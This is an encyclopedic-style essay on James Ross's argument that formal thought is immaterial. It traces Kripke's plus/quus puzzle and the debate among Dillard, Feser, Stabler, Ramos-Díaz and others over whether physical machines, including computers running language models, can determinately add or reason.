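# James Ross's argument that formal thought is immaterial, and its use against AI understanding

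## The argument and the puzzle about rules behind it

Materialism about the mind is the view that thinking is a wholly physical process. The American philosopher James Ross (1931–2010) argued against it in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). He held that when a person adds two numbers or draws a valid inference, the thinking has one exact form. He also held that no physical process has one exact form, so the thinking cannot be wholly physical. Everything that happens inside a calculator is physical, so if Ross is right, a calculator never adds. It only produces the numerals that adding would have produced. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," Ross wrote. He counted adding as a form of understanding, so on his view the calculator lacks understanding even when its answers are perfect. The same reasoning would apply to any wholly physical computer, including one that runs a language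 model, and no number of correct answers could count against it.

Ross taught at the University of Pennsylvania from 1962. He worked in the tradition that runs from Aristotle through Thomas Aquinas and the other Scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities, but he built this argument from twentieth-century analytic philosophy. He restated it in chapter 6 of his book *Thought and World* (2008). Peter Dillard attacked the argument in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). Edward Feser, a philosopher in the same Aristotelian tradition, defended it in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013) and filled in steps that Ross had only sketched. Dillard replied in *Ross revisited* (2014), and Feser answered on his blog in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017).

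### The syllogism

Feser takes over from Dillard a three-line statement of the argument:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

The inference is valid, because if everything in one class has a feature that nothing in another class has, the two classes share no members. The dispute is therefore over whether the premises are true and whether "determinate" has the same sense in both.

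Formal thinking is thinking whose correctness depends on its form. Ross's examples are adding, squaring, conjoining (combining statements into one that is true exactly when all of them are) and reasoning by modus ponens, the pattern "if p then q; p; therefore q". Each corresponds to what Ross called a pure function, an abstract operation that determines the result for every possible case. Addition, for example, determines the sum of every pair of numbers, including numbers too long to write down. Two functions are incompossible if they give different results in at least one possible case, so that nobody can perform both in the same act.

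In Ross's argument, a process or thought is determinate if it has one exact form or meaning and no incompatible one. It is indeterminate if no fact settles which of several it has. Feser cautions that this has nothing to do with causal determinism, quantum mechanics or free will. Each movement in a clockwork adding machine may follow strictly from the one before, but it could still be indeterminate which function the machine performs.

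Feser usually speaks of determinate meaning or content, while Ross's main argument concerns the form of thinking, meaning which function a person carries out. Ross mentions in a footnote that one could build a parallel argument from content. The difference matters when the argument is applied to machines. Few people suppose that a mechanical adding machine means anything by the numerals it displays, but Ross asked the further question of whether it performs addition.

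Ross used "physical process" broadly, to include patterns of cause and effect among physical states, such as a program running on a computer, as well as the movements of particular gears or currents. His reasons for the second premise start from a puzzle that Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, published in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with arithmetic and agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His suggestion is that she never used "+" for addition in the first place. She used it for another function, which Kripke named quus:

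x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All her past problems were like those in the first three rows. Even if she had added all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, her answers would fit both functions equally well. Real people have added numbers larger than 57, but for each person there is some number larger than any they have ever added, and the skeptic can define quus with that number instead.

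The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum, and it is correct as an answer to the question put in those symbols if "+" stands for addition. The skeptic disputes only that last condition. He grants that the woman remembers everything she ever did and calculates without error. He asks for some fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus, and that also shows why she ought to answer 125.

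She might reply that although she never told herself what to say about 68 and 57, she learned a general rule: count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. The skeptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless someone made the heap by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the result is 5. Her past use of "count" fits both meanings. If she says that the words "I mean plus, not quus" once ran through her head, he can ask what she meant by those words too. Any rule she uses to fix the meaning of another needs its own meaning fixed.

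Mental pictures also fail to settle whether she means plus or quus. If she imagines two clusters of dots merging into one, the picture fits both rules, because it doesn't determine what to do with clusters she has never pictured. Feser adds an example from Descartes. A person can think of a chiliagon, a figure with exactly 1,000 sides, and know that it is not a myriagon, which has 10,000. But the mental images of the two look the same, and both look like a circle, so the image cannot be what makes this a thought of a 1,000-sided figure.

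The most natural reply is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Kripke's skeptic answers that her dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and the question was what she ought to say, while a disposition is at best a guide to what she will say. Many philosophers think the appeal to dispositions can be saved. Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, reports that much of the work since 1982 has tried to save it, and she says the issues Kripke raised are still unresolved.

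The puzzle extends beyond arithmetic to ordinary words. Kripke's example is "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is. A speaker who has never seen furniture there has always used "table" in a way that fits both meanings. The skeptic begins with past meanings only because he needs his present words to state the problem. Once he has shown that no fact fixed what a speaker meant yesterday, the same reasoning applies to what the speaker means today. Kripke concludes on the skeptic's behalf that there can be "no such thing as meaning anything by any word". This conclusion is about what facts exist, not only about what people can find out, since according to Kripke even an omniscient God who knew every fact about the woman's past would not find one that settled what she meant.

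Kripke then described a "skeptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf, which gives up the search for such a fact. Under this solution, a community may properly say that a speaker means plus when her answers agree often enough with everyone else's. Kripke endorsed neither the skeptical argument nor this solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

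Ross drew a different conclusion from the puzzle. He argued that to add is to perform addition and no function incompatible with it, so if nothing about a machine settles whether it performs plus or quus, it performs neither. He held that people really do add, and concluded that a person is more than the kind of thing the puzzle applies to.

Kripke's skeptic did not limit himself to physical facts. He invited his opponent to cite anything at all, including the contents of her own mind, and still found nothing that fixed her meaning. Taken whole, the puzzle threatens determinate thought as much as determinate machinery, but Ross needs it to work only against the machinery. Feser concedes that Ross could have been clearer here. He replies that the mental items Kripke disposes of, sensations and images, are ones that Aristotelians always regarded as bodily, so Ross loses nothing by giving them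 up. That is a fair answer about images, but Ross still needs some further kind of mental act whose meaning is not open to reinterpretation. Kripke considered a proposal of that sort and called it "desperate". Ross insists on it mainly on the ground that anyone who denies having determinate thoughts must use them in the denial.

### Grue and gavagai

Ross cited two older puzzles alongside Kripke's. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before it. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue. A thousand such emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds not observed before that time are blue. Goodman's subject was induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones.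 Ross borrowed the pattern and compared it to drawing a curve through a finite set of points. For example, the sequence 1, 4, 9 fits both n² and n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), but the next term is 16 under the first rule and 22 under the second. The grue example by itself concerns what the evidence supports. An unexamined emerald has a color whatever anyone is entitled to predict about it, so Ross needs more than Goodman's example to show that a process itself has no definite form.

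In *Word and Object*, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or "temporal stage of a rabbit", a brief slice of a rabbit's history. Wherever one of these is present, so are the other two, and each translation can be made to fit everything the speaker does if the translations of other words are adjusted to match. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation right and the others wrong. He assumed, however, that behavior is the only evidence about meaning, and a reader who finds his conclusion absurd can blame that assumption, as the philosopher John Searle did. Kripke's skeptic doesn't make this assumption, which Feser gives as a reason for resting Ross's case more on Kripke than on Quine.

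### What the conclusion covers

Most recent arguments against materialism start from conscious feeling, but Ross argued from rationality alone. Feser borrows the philosopher Jerry Fodor's list of three features of minds that look hard to explain in physical terms. Many mental states are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to have them, such as smelling coffee or feeling a pain. Many are about something, which philosophers call intentionality. And many mental processes are rational, in that one thought follows logically from another.

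Ross's Aristotelian tradition did not need to argue from feeling or aboutness. A dog's desire for food is directed at the food, yet Aristotelians have always taken dogs to be wholly material. They find directedness even in lifeless things, such as the phosphorus on a match head, which tends to produce flame and heat rather than anything else. On Feser's account, feeling and aboutness came to look immaterial only after early modern philosophers redefined matter as colorless particles without inherent ends, a redefinition Aristotelians reject. The syllogism therefore does not settle whether a machine could be conscious.

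On this view, animals lack concepts. Feser uses an example from Hilary Putnam to show how a state can be directed at something and still be indeterminate. A dog is equally content with fresh meat, canned meat, or a vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes the same. Nothing about the dog settles which of these its inner state represents, and it makes no sense to ask whether the dog holds a false belief when it eats the protein. A person who thinks "this is meat" about the protein is mistaken. The word "intentionality" can hide this contrast, since many writers use it broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* applies it to the meanings of words and the contents of beliefs. Ross's argument does bear on intentionality in that broad sense, excluding only bare directedness.

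The conclusion is also weaker than the word "immaterial" suggests. Ross wrote that such thinking cannot be *wholly* physical, against the theory that thoughts are "no more than" physical, but he allowed that it may have a physical medium. Feser compares a thought to the proposition that snow is white, which English and German speakers express in different strings of sounds. The proposition is not identical to either string, but people grasp it through one or the other, and damage to the string can stop it from conveying anything. In the same way, human thought may need a working brain. Aquinas knew that an injury to a bodily organ could stop a man from understanding what he had understood before. Scans that link arithmetic to activity in some region of the brain are therefore no evidence against Ross, who expected thought to have a bodily side.

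In his footnotes, Ross also argued that the brain cannot be the organ of thought in the way the eye is the organ of sight, because a brain has a limited number of states while there is no limit to what a mind can in principle understand. The syllogism does not depend on this separate argument. It also does not explain what the non-physical side of thinking is or how it works with the brain. Ross admitted that how the mind abstracts a shape from a particular object lies beyond any known science.

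Ross also wanted to extend the first premise from formal thinking to all thinking. Any assertion, hope or intention one person has could also have been someone else's, and he inferred from this that every thought has a general form as definite as that of adding. He acknowledged that this is harder to make convincing than the claim about arithmetic and logic. If the premise holds only for formal thinking, the argument implies that machines cannot add or make valid inferences, but the conclusion that they cannot assert anything requires the broader premise.

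## Why Ross holds that no physical process performs one definite function

The second premise of the syllogism, that no physical process is determinate, has to hold for brains as well as calculators, so Ross could not base it on how any one machine works. He began with outputs. As with plus and quus, any finite record of correct sums also fits functions that differ from addition only at pairs nobody has tried. Ross offered a function that gives x + y up to a limit of 10⁴⁰ years and x + y + 1 beyond it. He set the limit past the expected life of the universe, so no machine will ever produce an answer that distinguishes this function from addition.

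Ross argued that even running a machine forever would not rule out every rival function. The machine could work through only even numbers, and two functions can agree on every even number but differ on the odd ones. Only a complete set of answers, one for every possible problem, would exclude every rival. No machine can produce that set, because while it works on one problem it could have been working on another.

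Ross held that whether a device adds depends on how it produces its answers, and that its outputs are only a symptom. He imagined a device that goes to an address, collects an encoded answer in an envelope and hands it over without decoding it. Its outputs could match addition perfectly, yet it would not be adding. Examining a machine's mechanisms would not settle the matter either, because Ross held that a physical process stays "formally vague" however minutely one describes them. He argued that adding cannot be the same thing as the turning of certain gears, because then an electronic calculator could not add. It would have to be a pattern of cause and effect that gears and circuits share. Functionalists identify mental states with patterns of this kind, holding that anything with the right causal organization has the state. Ross answered that for any such pattern, rival functions link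 the earlier states to the later ones equally well.

### From "undetermined" to "not performed"

If nothing physical settles whether a machine performs addition or a rival function, Kripke's skeptic would say that there is no fact about which one it performs, while Ross concluded that it performs neither. Indeterminacy does not usually support that kind of conclusion. There may be no fact about whether a man who has lost about half his hair is bald, but it doesn't follow that he is not bald. Ross's conclusion follows only because he required a process to exclude every incompatible function in order to realize one at all. A functionalist can use a looser condition, that a machine implements a function if its states correspond step by step to the stages of a calculation. One machine may then implement several functions, and addition can be one of them.

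Antonio Ramos-Díaz, who defended Ross's argument in his doctoral thesis, *Mind and Formal Structures*, rejects this reply. In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (2026), he argues that a machine which performed two incompossible functions in the same respect would make contradictory claims true. For example, the correct answer in some untried case would be both 125 and 5. He summarizes the point as "If it realizes all, it realizes none." He also rejects the suggestion that the machine performs one or the other, because some physical fact would then have to determine which one.

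A defender of the looser relation can reply that 125 is correct for the machine as an adder and 5 for it as a quadder, much as a move can be legal in one game and illegal in another. But then the machine has no function of its own, which is most of what Ross wanted to show. Ramos-Díaz draws a narrower conclusion, that no machine follows a mathematical rule solely in virtue of its physical properties. On this view, designers and users could help determine which rule a machine follows.

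### Breakdowns

An engineer may object that she doesn't need a complete record of outputs, because she can open the machine, trace how it carries digits, and work out what it would do with numbers it has never received. Kripke answered this objection in lectures in 1984, after hinting at the answer in a footnote to his 1982 book. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of one lecture. Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) gave an earlier account, which Feser summarized on his blog.

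Kripke started from the fact that real machines break. Gears stick, parts melt, and every machine eventually stops. If an engineer correctly predicts everything a machine will do, her predictions will include some wrong answers and eventually no answers. To conclude that the machine multiplies, she has to set those cases aside as errors. Burgess defines a rival function, "nultiplication", which gives the product when the numbers are below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Giving zero above N would be an error if the machine were a multiplier, but correct if it were a nultiplier. So the engineer cannot tell which outputs are errors until she knows which function the machine computes, and she cannot work out that function from its behavior until she knows which outputs are errors. Buechner treats this circularity as central to the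 argument.

On Burgess's account, an object malfunctions relative to a program, so malfunctioning is not a physical property in the way that mass is. Once somebody has specified the program, the physical facts may well determine whether the object departs from it, but they don't determine which program applies.

The designer of an ordinary calculator can say which function it performs. Kripke contrasted this with an object that fell from the sky, and a brain is like that object, since no human designed it. Feser reports Buechner's argument that evolution does not determine the function either, because for any program that natural selection might have given us, there is an alternative with the same survival value. Feser adds that a divine programmer would not help, because the meaning of a person's thoughts would then lie in God's mind, as the meaning of a sentence lies in the minds of those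 who use it.

The computer scientist Edward Stabler, who had heard one of Kripke's talks, disagreed, arguing in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the standard account of computing a function survives with a very minor addition. His definition, which Ramos-Díaz quotes, requires a way of matching the system's physical inputs and outputs to the numbers that the function takes and returns. Physical laws must also guarantee that, in certain circumstances and if the system operated normally for long enough, each input would lead to the output that the function specifies. Stabler's example was a conductor that receives a sequence of voltage pulses and passes on the same number of pulses. If n pulses stand for the number n, the conductor computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives.

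Ramos-Díaz argues that the behavior of Stabler's conductor also fits a function other than identity. Suppose the conductor can carry at most 10 pulses and emits nothing when it receives more. The function "quidentity" returns its input up to 10 and 0 above that. Since no pulses stand for 0, everything the conductor actually does fits quidentity. Stabler would say that in normal operation it would carry 11 pulses. Following Buechner, Ramos-Díaz replies that Stabler is assuming that the conductor computes identity when he calls this normal, because a device that computes quidentity normally emits nothing when it receives 11 pulses.

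This charge of circularity is hasty, because Stabler could describe the favored conditions in physical terms, for example as intact copper below a certain temperature, without mentioning any function. It would then be a physical fact that the conductor would carry 11 pulses under those conditions. But he has no physical reason to judge the conductor by those conditions rather than by the ones it is actually in. Both functions may satisfy his definition, each under its own conditions. If so, he has defended the claim that physical systems compute functions, but not the claim Ross denies, which is that each system computes one function in particular.

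### The logic gate

In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, Dillard objected that an AND gate differs determinately from an OR gate, so some physical devices do have definite logical functions. Feser replied that nothing in a circuit shows whether it is an AND gate or a malfunctioning gate of another kind, and that this depends on the designer's intentions. A gate in perfect working order makes a simpler case. Take one whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

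| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

A logic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means true, and OR if high means false. It has only four possible input combinations and can process them all, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on untested cases or a possible breakdown. Someone who knew everything about the voltages would still need to know which one stands for true to tell which function the gate computes.

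This helps Feser against Dillard's example, but it does not show that the designer fixes the function. A user who wires the gate into a circuit where low means true has an OR gate, whatever the designer intended. The physics also limits the gate to 8 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, even with a separate convention for each of the three wires. Exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one input is true, is not among the 8. Dillard could also appeal to the voltages themselves, since the output is high exactly when both inputs are high, and that is a definite pattern whatever it stands for. Feser could not answer this by pointing to the choice of conventions, and would have to return to Kripke's argument about breakdowns.

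People can accept this kind of indeterminacy without concluding that thought is immaterial. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, argue that except in special cases a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes. They conclude that scientists should be careful about explaining a neural system by saying it computes a particular function. They also find some support for the idea that a single neural structure can perform several cognitive functions.

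### Ignorance or indeterminacy

Dillard also objected that Ross had shown only that observers cannot tell which function a process performs. Feser quotes Dillard's 2014 example. In mitosis, a cell forms two nuclei, each with an exact copy of the original chromosomes. In "schmitosis", the same happens for the first 10ⁿ divisions, but any later division yields an entirely different set of chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, yet nobody concludes that cells undergo neither process, or that mitosis is immaterial. Dillard suggested that mitosis is physical although it cannot be reduced to lower-level physical facts, and that the same might be true of formal thinking.

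Feser answers that mitosis and adding are not parallel, because mitosis has no semantic content. This answer suits his own version of the argument, which concerns meaning, better than Ross's, which concerns function. Ross's article suggests a better one. Ross accepted that benzene rings and carbon crystals have definite structures, but said these are not pure functions because their descriptions include the kind of matter involved. Mitosis looks similar. If a cell copies its chromosomes and separates the copies, that is mitosis, whatever happens in later divisions. Adding, as Ross understood it, settles the result for every pair of numbers, so whether a process is adding depends partly on sums that are never computed. A critic can still ask why "adding" should not also name a kind of physical process, such as carrying digits by certain steps, and imply no more about untried cases than "mitosis"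 does.

The philosopher Scott Soames found an ambiguity in Kripke's use of the word "determine". Saying that one set of facts determines another can mean that the second could not have been different while the first stayed the same, or that someone could work out the second from the first by reasoning alone. If a glass contains H₂O, it must contain water, but people could not work this out by reasoning alone, because they needed chemistry to discover that water is H₂O. So even if nobody could deduce what a speaker means from the physical facts, those facts might still guarantee it.

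A related objection to Ross is that, in a world with deterministic laws, a complete physical description of a machine determines what it would print for every input, including the effect of each worn gear. The physical facts taken together therefore leave no output open. If Ross meant only that the facts known at a given time leave some outputs open, he was describing a limit on our knowledge of the machine.

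Kripke's argument about breakdowns partly answers this objection. A complete description might imply that a machine would print 5 for 68 + 57 without implying that 5 is an error. The critic could reply that the machine simply computes whatever function describes its complete behavior, breakdowns included. A physical process would then have one definite function, which contradicts the second premise. But that function would never be addition, because no real machine gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers. Ross could therefore restate the premise to say that no physical process is determinately a case of addition, and most of his argument would still hold.

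Soames's own distinction is harder to answer. Ramos-Díaz does not discuss Soames, but he argues against the view that physical facts guarantee a machine's function. He imagines taking the conductor, physically unchanged, to a planet where quidentity is the standard function. People there call it an excellent quidentity device, while people here call it a limited identity device, and no physical fact shows that either group is wrong. He replies that anyone who insists the function cannot vary while the physical properties stay the same is assuming the point in dispute. But the thought experiment doesn't establish that the function can vary. Two groups can disagree about a question that has a definite answer, and if Soames is right, the physical facts could determine that answer without allowing anyone to deduce it.

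### Surroundings, causal powers and natural functions

The philosopher Brian Leftow granted that processes in the brain do not fix the content of thought, but suggested that the brain together with its physical environment might. Feser replies that Quine's linguist could observe the speaker's surroundings, including the rabbit, and still had several translations to choose from. Feser also extends Kripke's argument by treating the brain and its environment, up to the whole universe, as parts of one large machine. One can then ask again whether the person's next answer is a correct sum or an error in a system that quadds. Ramos-Díaz's premise likewise covers all physical properties, inside or outside the head. If the argument about breakdowns works at all, it works here, since making the machine larger does not determine which program it runs. The environment also helps less with addition than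 with a word like "water", which can refer to the water nearby, whereas a heap of marbles fits counting and quounting equally well.

Dillard also objected, from within Ross's own Aristotelian tradition, that if a match is directed at flame and heat, this looks like a determinate physical process. Feser answers that forms exist in matter only in individual and imperfect instances, so a physical power merely approximates an ideal function, as a drawn circle approximates a perfect one. In 1992, however, Ross said he meant a different kind of indeterminacy. Real falling bodies obey the textbook law only roughly, because of air and the pull of other objects, but Ross claimed that even a body falling in a vacuum would satisfy some incompatible law just as well. According to Feser, Ross relied on idealization more clearly in *Thought and World*.

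A further objection is that Kripke assumed nature contains no purposes, so an output counts as an error only relative to somebody's intentions. Burgess makes this assumption explicit and adds that biology gave up purposes after Darwin, as physics had done long before. Aristotelians, however, hold that a heart that fails to pump is defective by its own nature. If the brain had a natural power whose end was adding, a wrong sum would be a real failure even without a designer. Feser concedes that an Aristotelian must take this answer to Kripke seriously, but points out that a materialist cannot use it without giving up the modern conception of matter. Kripke's argument therefore supports Ross's second premise better on the materialist's view of matter than on Ross's own.

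Materialists can also draw on David Lewis, an American philosopher who held that some distinctions mark real divisions in nature and others do not. Green, for example, is a more natural property than grue. Followers of Lewis apply this idea to Kripke's puzzle and say that a person means the most natural of the functions that roughly fit their answers. Burgess compares this to cutting a diamond, where a few taps on a small part of the surface split the crystal along one of its own planes. The same idea would break Buechner's circle. Addition is far more natural than a function that matches addition until a certain gear sticks, so the machine adds, and whatever it prints after the gear sticks is an error.

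Kripke considered a similar proposal, that people mean the simplest function that their answers approximate. He objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. The second objection does not apply to Lewis's proposal, because his natural divisions do not depend on human judgment. Burgess says he can meet the idea only with an "incredulous stare", and leaves open whether Kripke could do better. Ramos-Díaz does not address Lewis's proposal. A defender of Ross could reply that the naturalness of addition is not a physical property of any machine, so a machine's physical properties alone still would not make it add. But this would not show that minds are immaterial, since naturalness would help a calculator count as adding just as much as it would help a person.

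A drawback of Lewis's approach is that if someone built a device to compute quus, with a threshold too high for it ever to reach, the device would count as an adding machine despite its builder's intentions. A materialist who accepts that result, and accepts that nature has such divisions, can reject Ross's second premise.

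## Why Ross holds that human reasoning has a definite form

If people only approximate adding, as Ross says machines do, then the second premise doesn't separate people from machines. The argument also needs its first premise, that all formal thinking is determinate. Ross defended it mainly by asking what it takes for a single piece of reasoning to be valid.

An argument form is valid if no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. Suppose a man reasons that if it rained last night the grass is wet, that it did rain, and that the grass is therefore wet. This is modus ponens, which leads from true premises to a true conclusion on any subject, even in arguments too long for anyone to state. Ross inferred that the man's single inference already has this guarantee. Compare a rule that gives the same conclusion as modus ponens for premises of up to a million words, but the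 opposite conclusion for longer ones. Every inference the man will ever make fits both rules. Ross argued that if nothing about the man's thinking made it a case of one rule rather than the other, it would lack the guarantee. Thinking that only came close to modus ponens would also lack it, because a form that only usually preserves truth is not valid.

Ross admitted in a footnote that a valid inference also has invalid forms. The man's inference, for example, has the form "P, therefore C". Ross required only that the inference also determinately have some valid form. A critic may ask why the inference can't then be a case of both modus ponens and the million-word rule. Ross would answer that "P, therefore C" describes the same inference in less detail, while modus ponens and the million-word rule are competing descriptions at the same level of detail.

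The critic can also distinguish the man's argument from his reasoning. Given what his three statements mean, the first two cannot be true while the third is false, so his argument is valid whichever rule he followed, and even if nothing determines which one it was. Ross could reply that if the man were wholly physical, nothing would determine what "if" means either. But that reply depends on the content of thoughts, and Ross had meant to argue from their form alone.

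### Adding and getting it wrong

Ross said that when he adds 11 and 11, he does something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22 if he had made no mistake. He treated limits of memory and vocabulary as accidental to his reasoning. For instance, he could not reason by modus ponens in Portuguese because he did not know enough of the language, but this did not change what he did when he reasoned in English.

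On this view a person can add and still get the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions fixed what she meant by "+", she would mean a different function and 28 would be correct, but most people would say she is adding badly. Ross agreed that mistakes can show the ability to add, and distinguished adding incorrectly from guessing, estimating, or "following a routine or algorithm".

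The contrast between adding and following a routine is awkward, because anyone who adds long numbers on paper follows a routine. Ross presumably meant following one without understanding it, since he counted adding as a form of understanding. The example of Smith shows that people judge her answer by the standard of addition, but not that the standard comes from her own thinking, since her teacher could have supplied it.

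### Four costs of denying it

Feser names Bernard Williams and Daniel Dennett among the philosophers who accept that thoughts have no determinate content. Ross imagined an opponent of this kind saying that nobody really adds, just as no physical object is a perfect triangle. Feser finds four problems with this position, some of which Ross had only hinted at.

Denying that human reasoning has a definite form is wildly implausible, because people are more certain that they sometimes add than they are of any philosophical premise that implies they never do. It is also hard to see how anyone could have built up large bodies of knowledge like mathematics and logic without determinate thinking. Natural science relies on both, yet philosophers such as Quine and Dennett appeal to science when they deny determinate meaning.

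An opponent can answer the second point by extending the comparison with triangles: mathematicians might manage with thinking that is only very reliable, just as carpenters manage without perfect rectangles. But people can say how far a door is from rectangular because they know what a perfect rectangle is. Ross asked for a similar account of how simulating addition differs from adding, and he doubted that anyone could give one without thinking of addition itself.

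The third problem with denying determinate thought is that if nobody ever reasons in a valid form, those who deny it have no valid argument for their position. Dillard replied that validity does not depend on facts about thinking. In a passage that Feser quotes, Dillard argues that if a naturalist states the theory in a formal language, whether one sentence of that language follows from others has nothing to do with human thought. Feser accepts that modus ponens might be valid whatever anyone thinks, but he asks whether anyone's thinking would ever conform to it rather than to some invalid form.

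Dillard is right that a sequence of sentences can be a valid proof regardless of what its author was thinking. But the sentences belong to a formal language only if their symbols are assigned meanings, and the same marks could belong to another language in which the proof fails. The naturalist would have to explain what makes the first language the one in use.

### Whether the denial defeats itself

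The fourth objection to denying that human reasoning has a definite form is meant to be decisive. Ross argued that a person must know definitely what adding is to deny that anyone adds, because otherwise the denial would not be about adding, and that knowing this already involves a determinate thought. He made the same point about doubt. If a man suspects that he only seems to add but has a clear idea of what adding would be, that idea is determinate even if his suspicion is correct.

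However, a denial can be true even if its words have no exact meaning. "Bald" has no sharp boundary, but in a room where everyone has thick hair, "nobody here is bald" is true wherever one draws the line. Someone who denies determinate thought could treat "plus" the same way. If nothing settles whether the word stands for addition or quaddition, "nobody determinately means plus" may be true on both readings, so the speaker need not have a particular one in mind.

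This defense works only if the skeptic reinterprets one word at a time. The skeptic's puzzle also applies to "nobody" and "determinately", and no sentence stays true under every reinterpretation of its words. The speaker then has to say that the sentence has an established use and that this is enough.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi have argued that it is not enough for a sentence to have a use. If a sentence has a use, people can use it correctly or incorrectly, and something must settle which rule separates the two. For example, suppose Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" Under one rule, this is correct if he plans to write a fugue. Another rule gives the same result until a certain date, after which the sentence is correct only if he plans to write a novel. Someone who holds that there are no facts about meaning cannot say that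 the first rule is the one that applies. This is a better objection than Ross's because it applies to the usable sentence and doesn't assume that the speaker has any definite thought about addition.

Neither objection proves that determinate thoughts exist. Ross's shows at most that if anyone definitely denies them, at least one exists. His opponent can accept this and add that nobody definitely denies anything, in Ross's sense of "definitely". The opponent can still use the notion of determinate meaning to show people who believe in it the problems it leads to. Ross foresaw the claim that we cannot even definitely deny that we add, and called it "beyond credibility". He may be right, but then the fourth difficulty is a more extreme case of the first, implausibility, rather than a contradiction. Feser goes further and says that the denial "cannot in principle be true", but that doesn't follow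 from the fact that nobody could coherently assert it. For example, "Nobody has ever written anything" is false whenever someone writes it down, but it was true before writing existed.

### Community agreement and odd looks

Kripke himself called the conclusion that no one means anything "incredible and self-defeating". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his skeptical solution keeps the claim that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means plus, but rejects the claim that she means nothing. The question becomes what use people have for saying that she means plus when her answers agree with theirs. In Kripke's example, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts out apples up to five. As long as their responses keep agreeing in this way, each may say that the other means five by "five". On this view, Smith's answer of 28 is a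 mistake because other people answer 38. If a person had lived alone since birth, there would be no one else's answers to compare with hers, and whatever seemed right to her would be right.

Dillard suggested that a materialist could adopt this solution and reject Ross's first premise. This would make the first difficulty much less serious, because the materialist could still say that accountants add in the ordinary sense. They would lack only the determinate thinking that Ross describes.

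Feser replies, following Searle, that supporters of the skeptical solution must know what they mean by "agreement", and that the skeptic can ask whether they really mean "quagreement". This would be decisive if they used agreement to establish which function a speaker means, but they treat it as a brute fact that people respond alike. A community's answers are also finite, so they cannot rule out a version of quus with a high enough threshold, and supporters do not claim that they can.

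Ross could still object that when people say someone is adding, they mean more than this. Kripke seems to have had a similar doubt. Reinikainen (2024), in *Kripke against Kripkenstein*, points out that Kripke compared the skeptical solution to Berkeley's claim that ordinary people mean only a certain kind of idea by "material object". Kripke thought such philosophical claims "almost invariably suspect".

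Quine's version of the proposal relies on what he called "bizarreness reactions", such as blank stares and rolled eyes. On this view, people mean something by their words, in a minimal sense, as long as what they say does not provoke such reactions. Feser answers with examples from teaching logic:

| Argument | Valid? | How it strikes beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue. But 2 + 2 is not 5. So the sky is blue. | Yes | Odd |
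| If the sky is green, then water is flammable. The sky is green. So water is flammable. | Yes | Odd |
| If it is raining, then the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it is raining. | No | Fine |

He adds that the third argument would stay invalid even if every logician came to accept it. These examples show that reactions are a poor test of validity, but Dillard offered reactions as a test of meaning. Dillard could reply that reactions show whether a speaker uses "or" and "if" as others do, and that logic then determines which arguments are valid.

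Feser also argues that a puzzled look is as open to reinterpretation as a word. A follower of Quine could reply that the look need not mean anything to show a speaker that she has departed from common usage. But people can react only to cases that arise, so their reactions cannot settle whether she means plus or quus if the two differ only for numbers that nobody ever adds. Quine accepted this kind of indeterminacy. That leaves Feser's objection that indeterminacy is incoherent, which depends on the argument about self-refutation.

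### How an immaterial thought could be determinate

Kripke's skeptic looks in the mind as well as the body for a fact that settles whether someone means plus or quus, and claims to find none, so calling a thought immaterial does not make it determinate. An immaterial calculator would fit both functions as well as a physical one does. Ross's position depends on the sui generis view of meaning, which holds that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that cannot be explained by behavior, images, dispositions or brain states.

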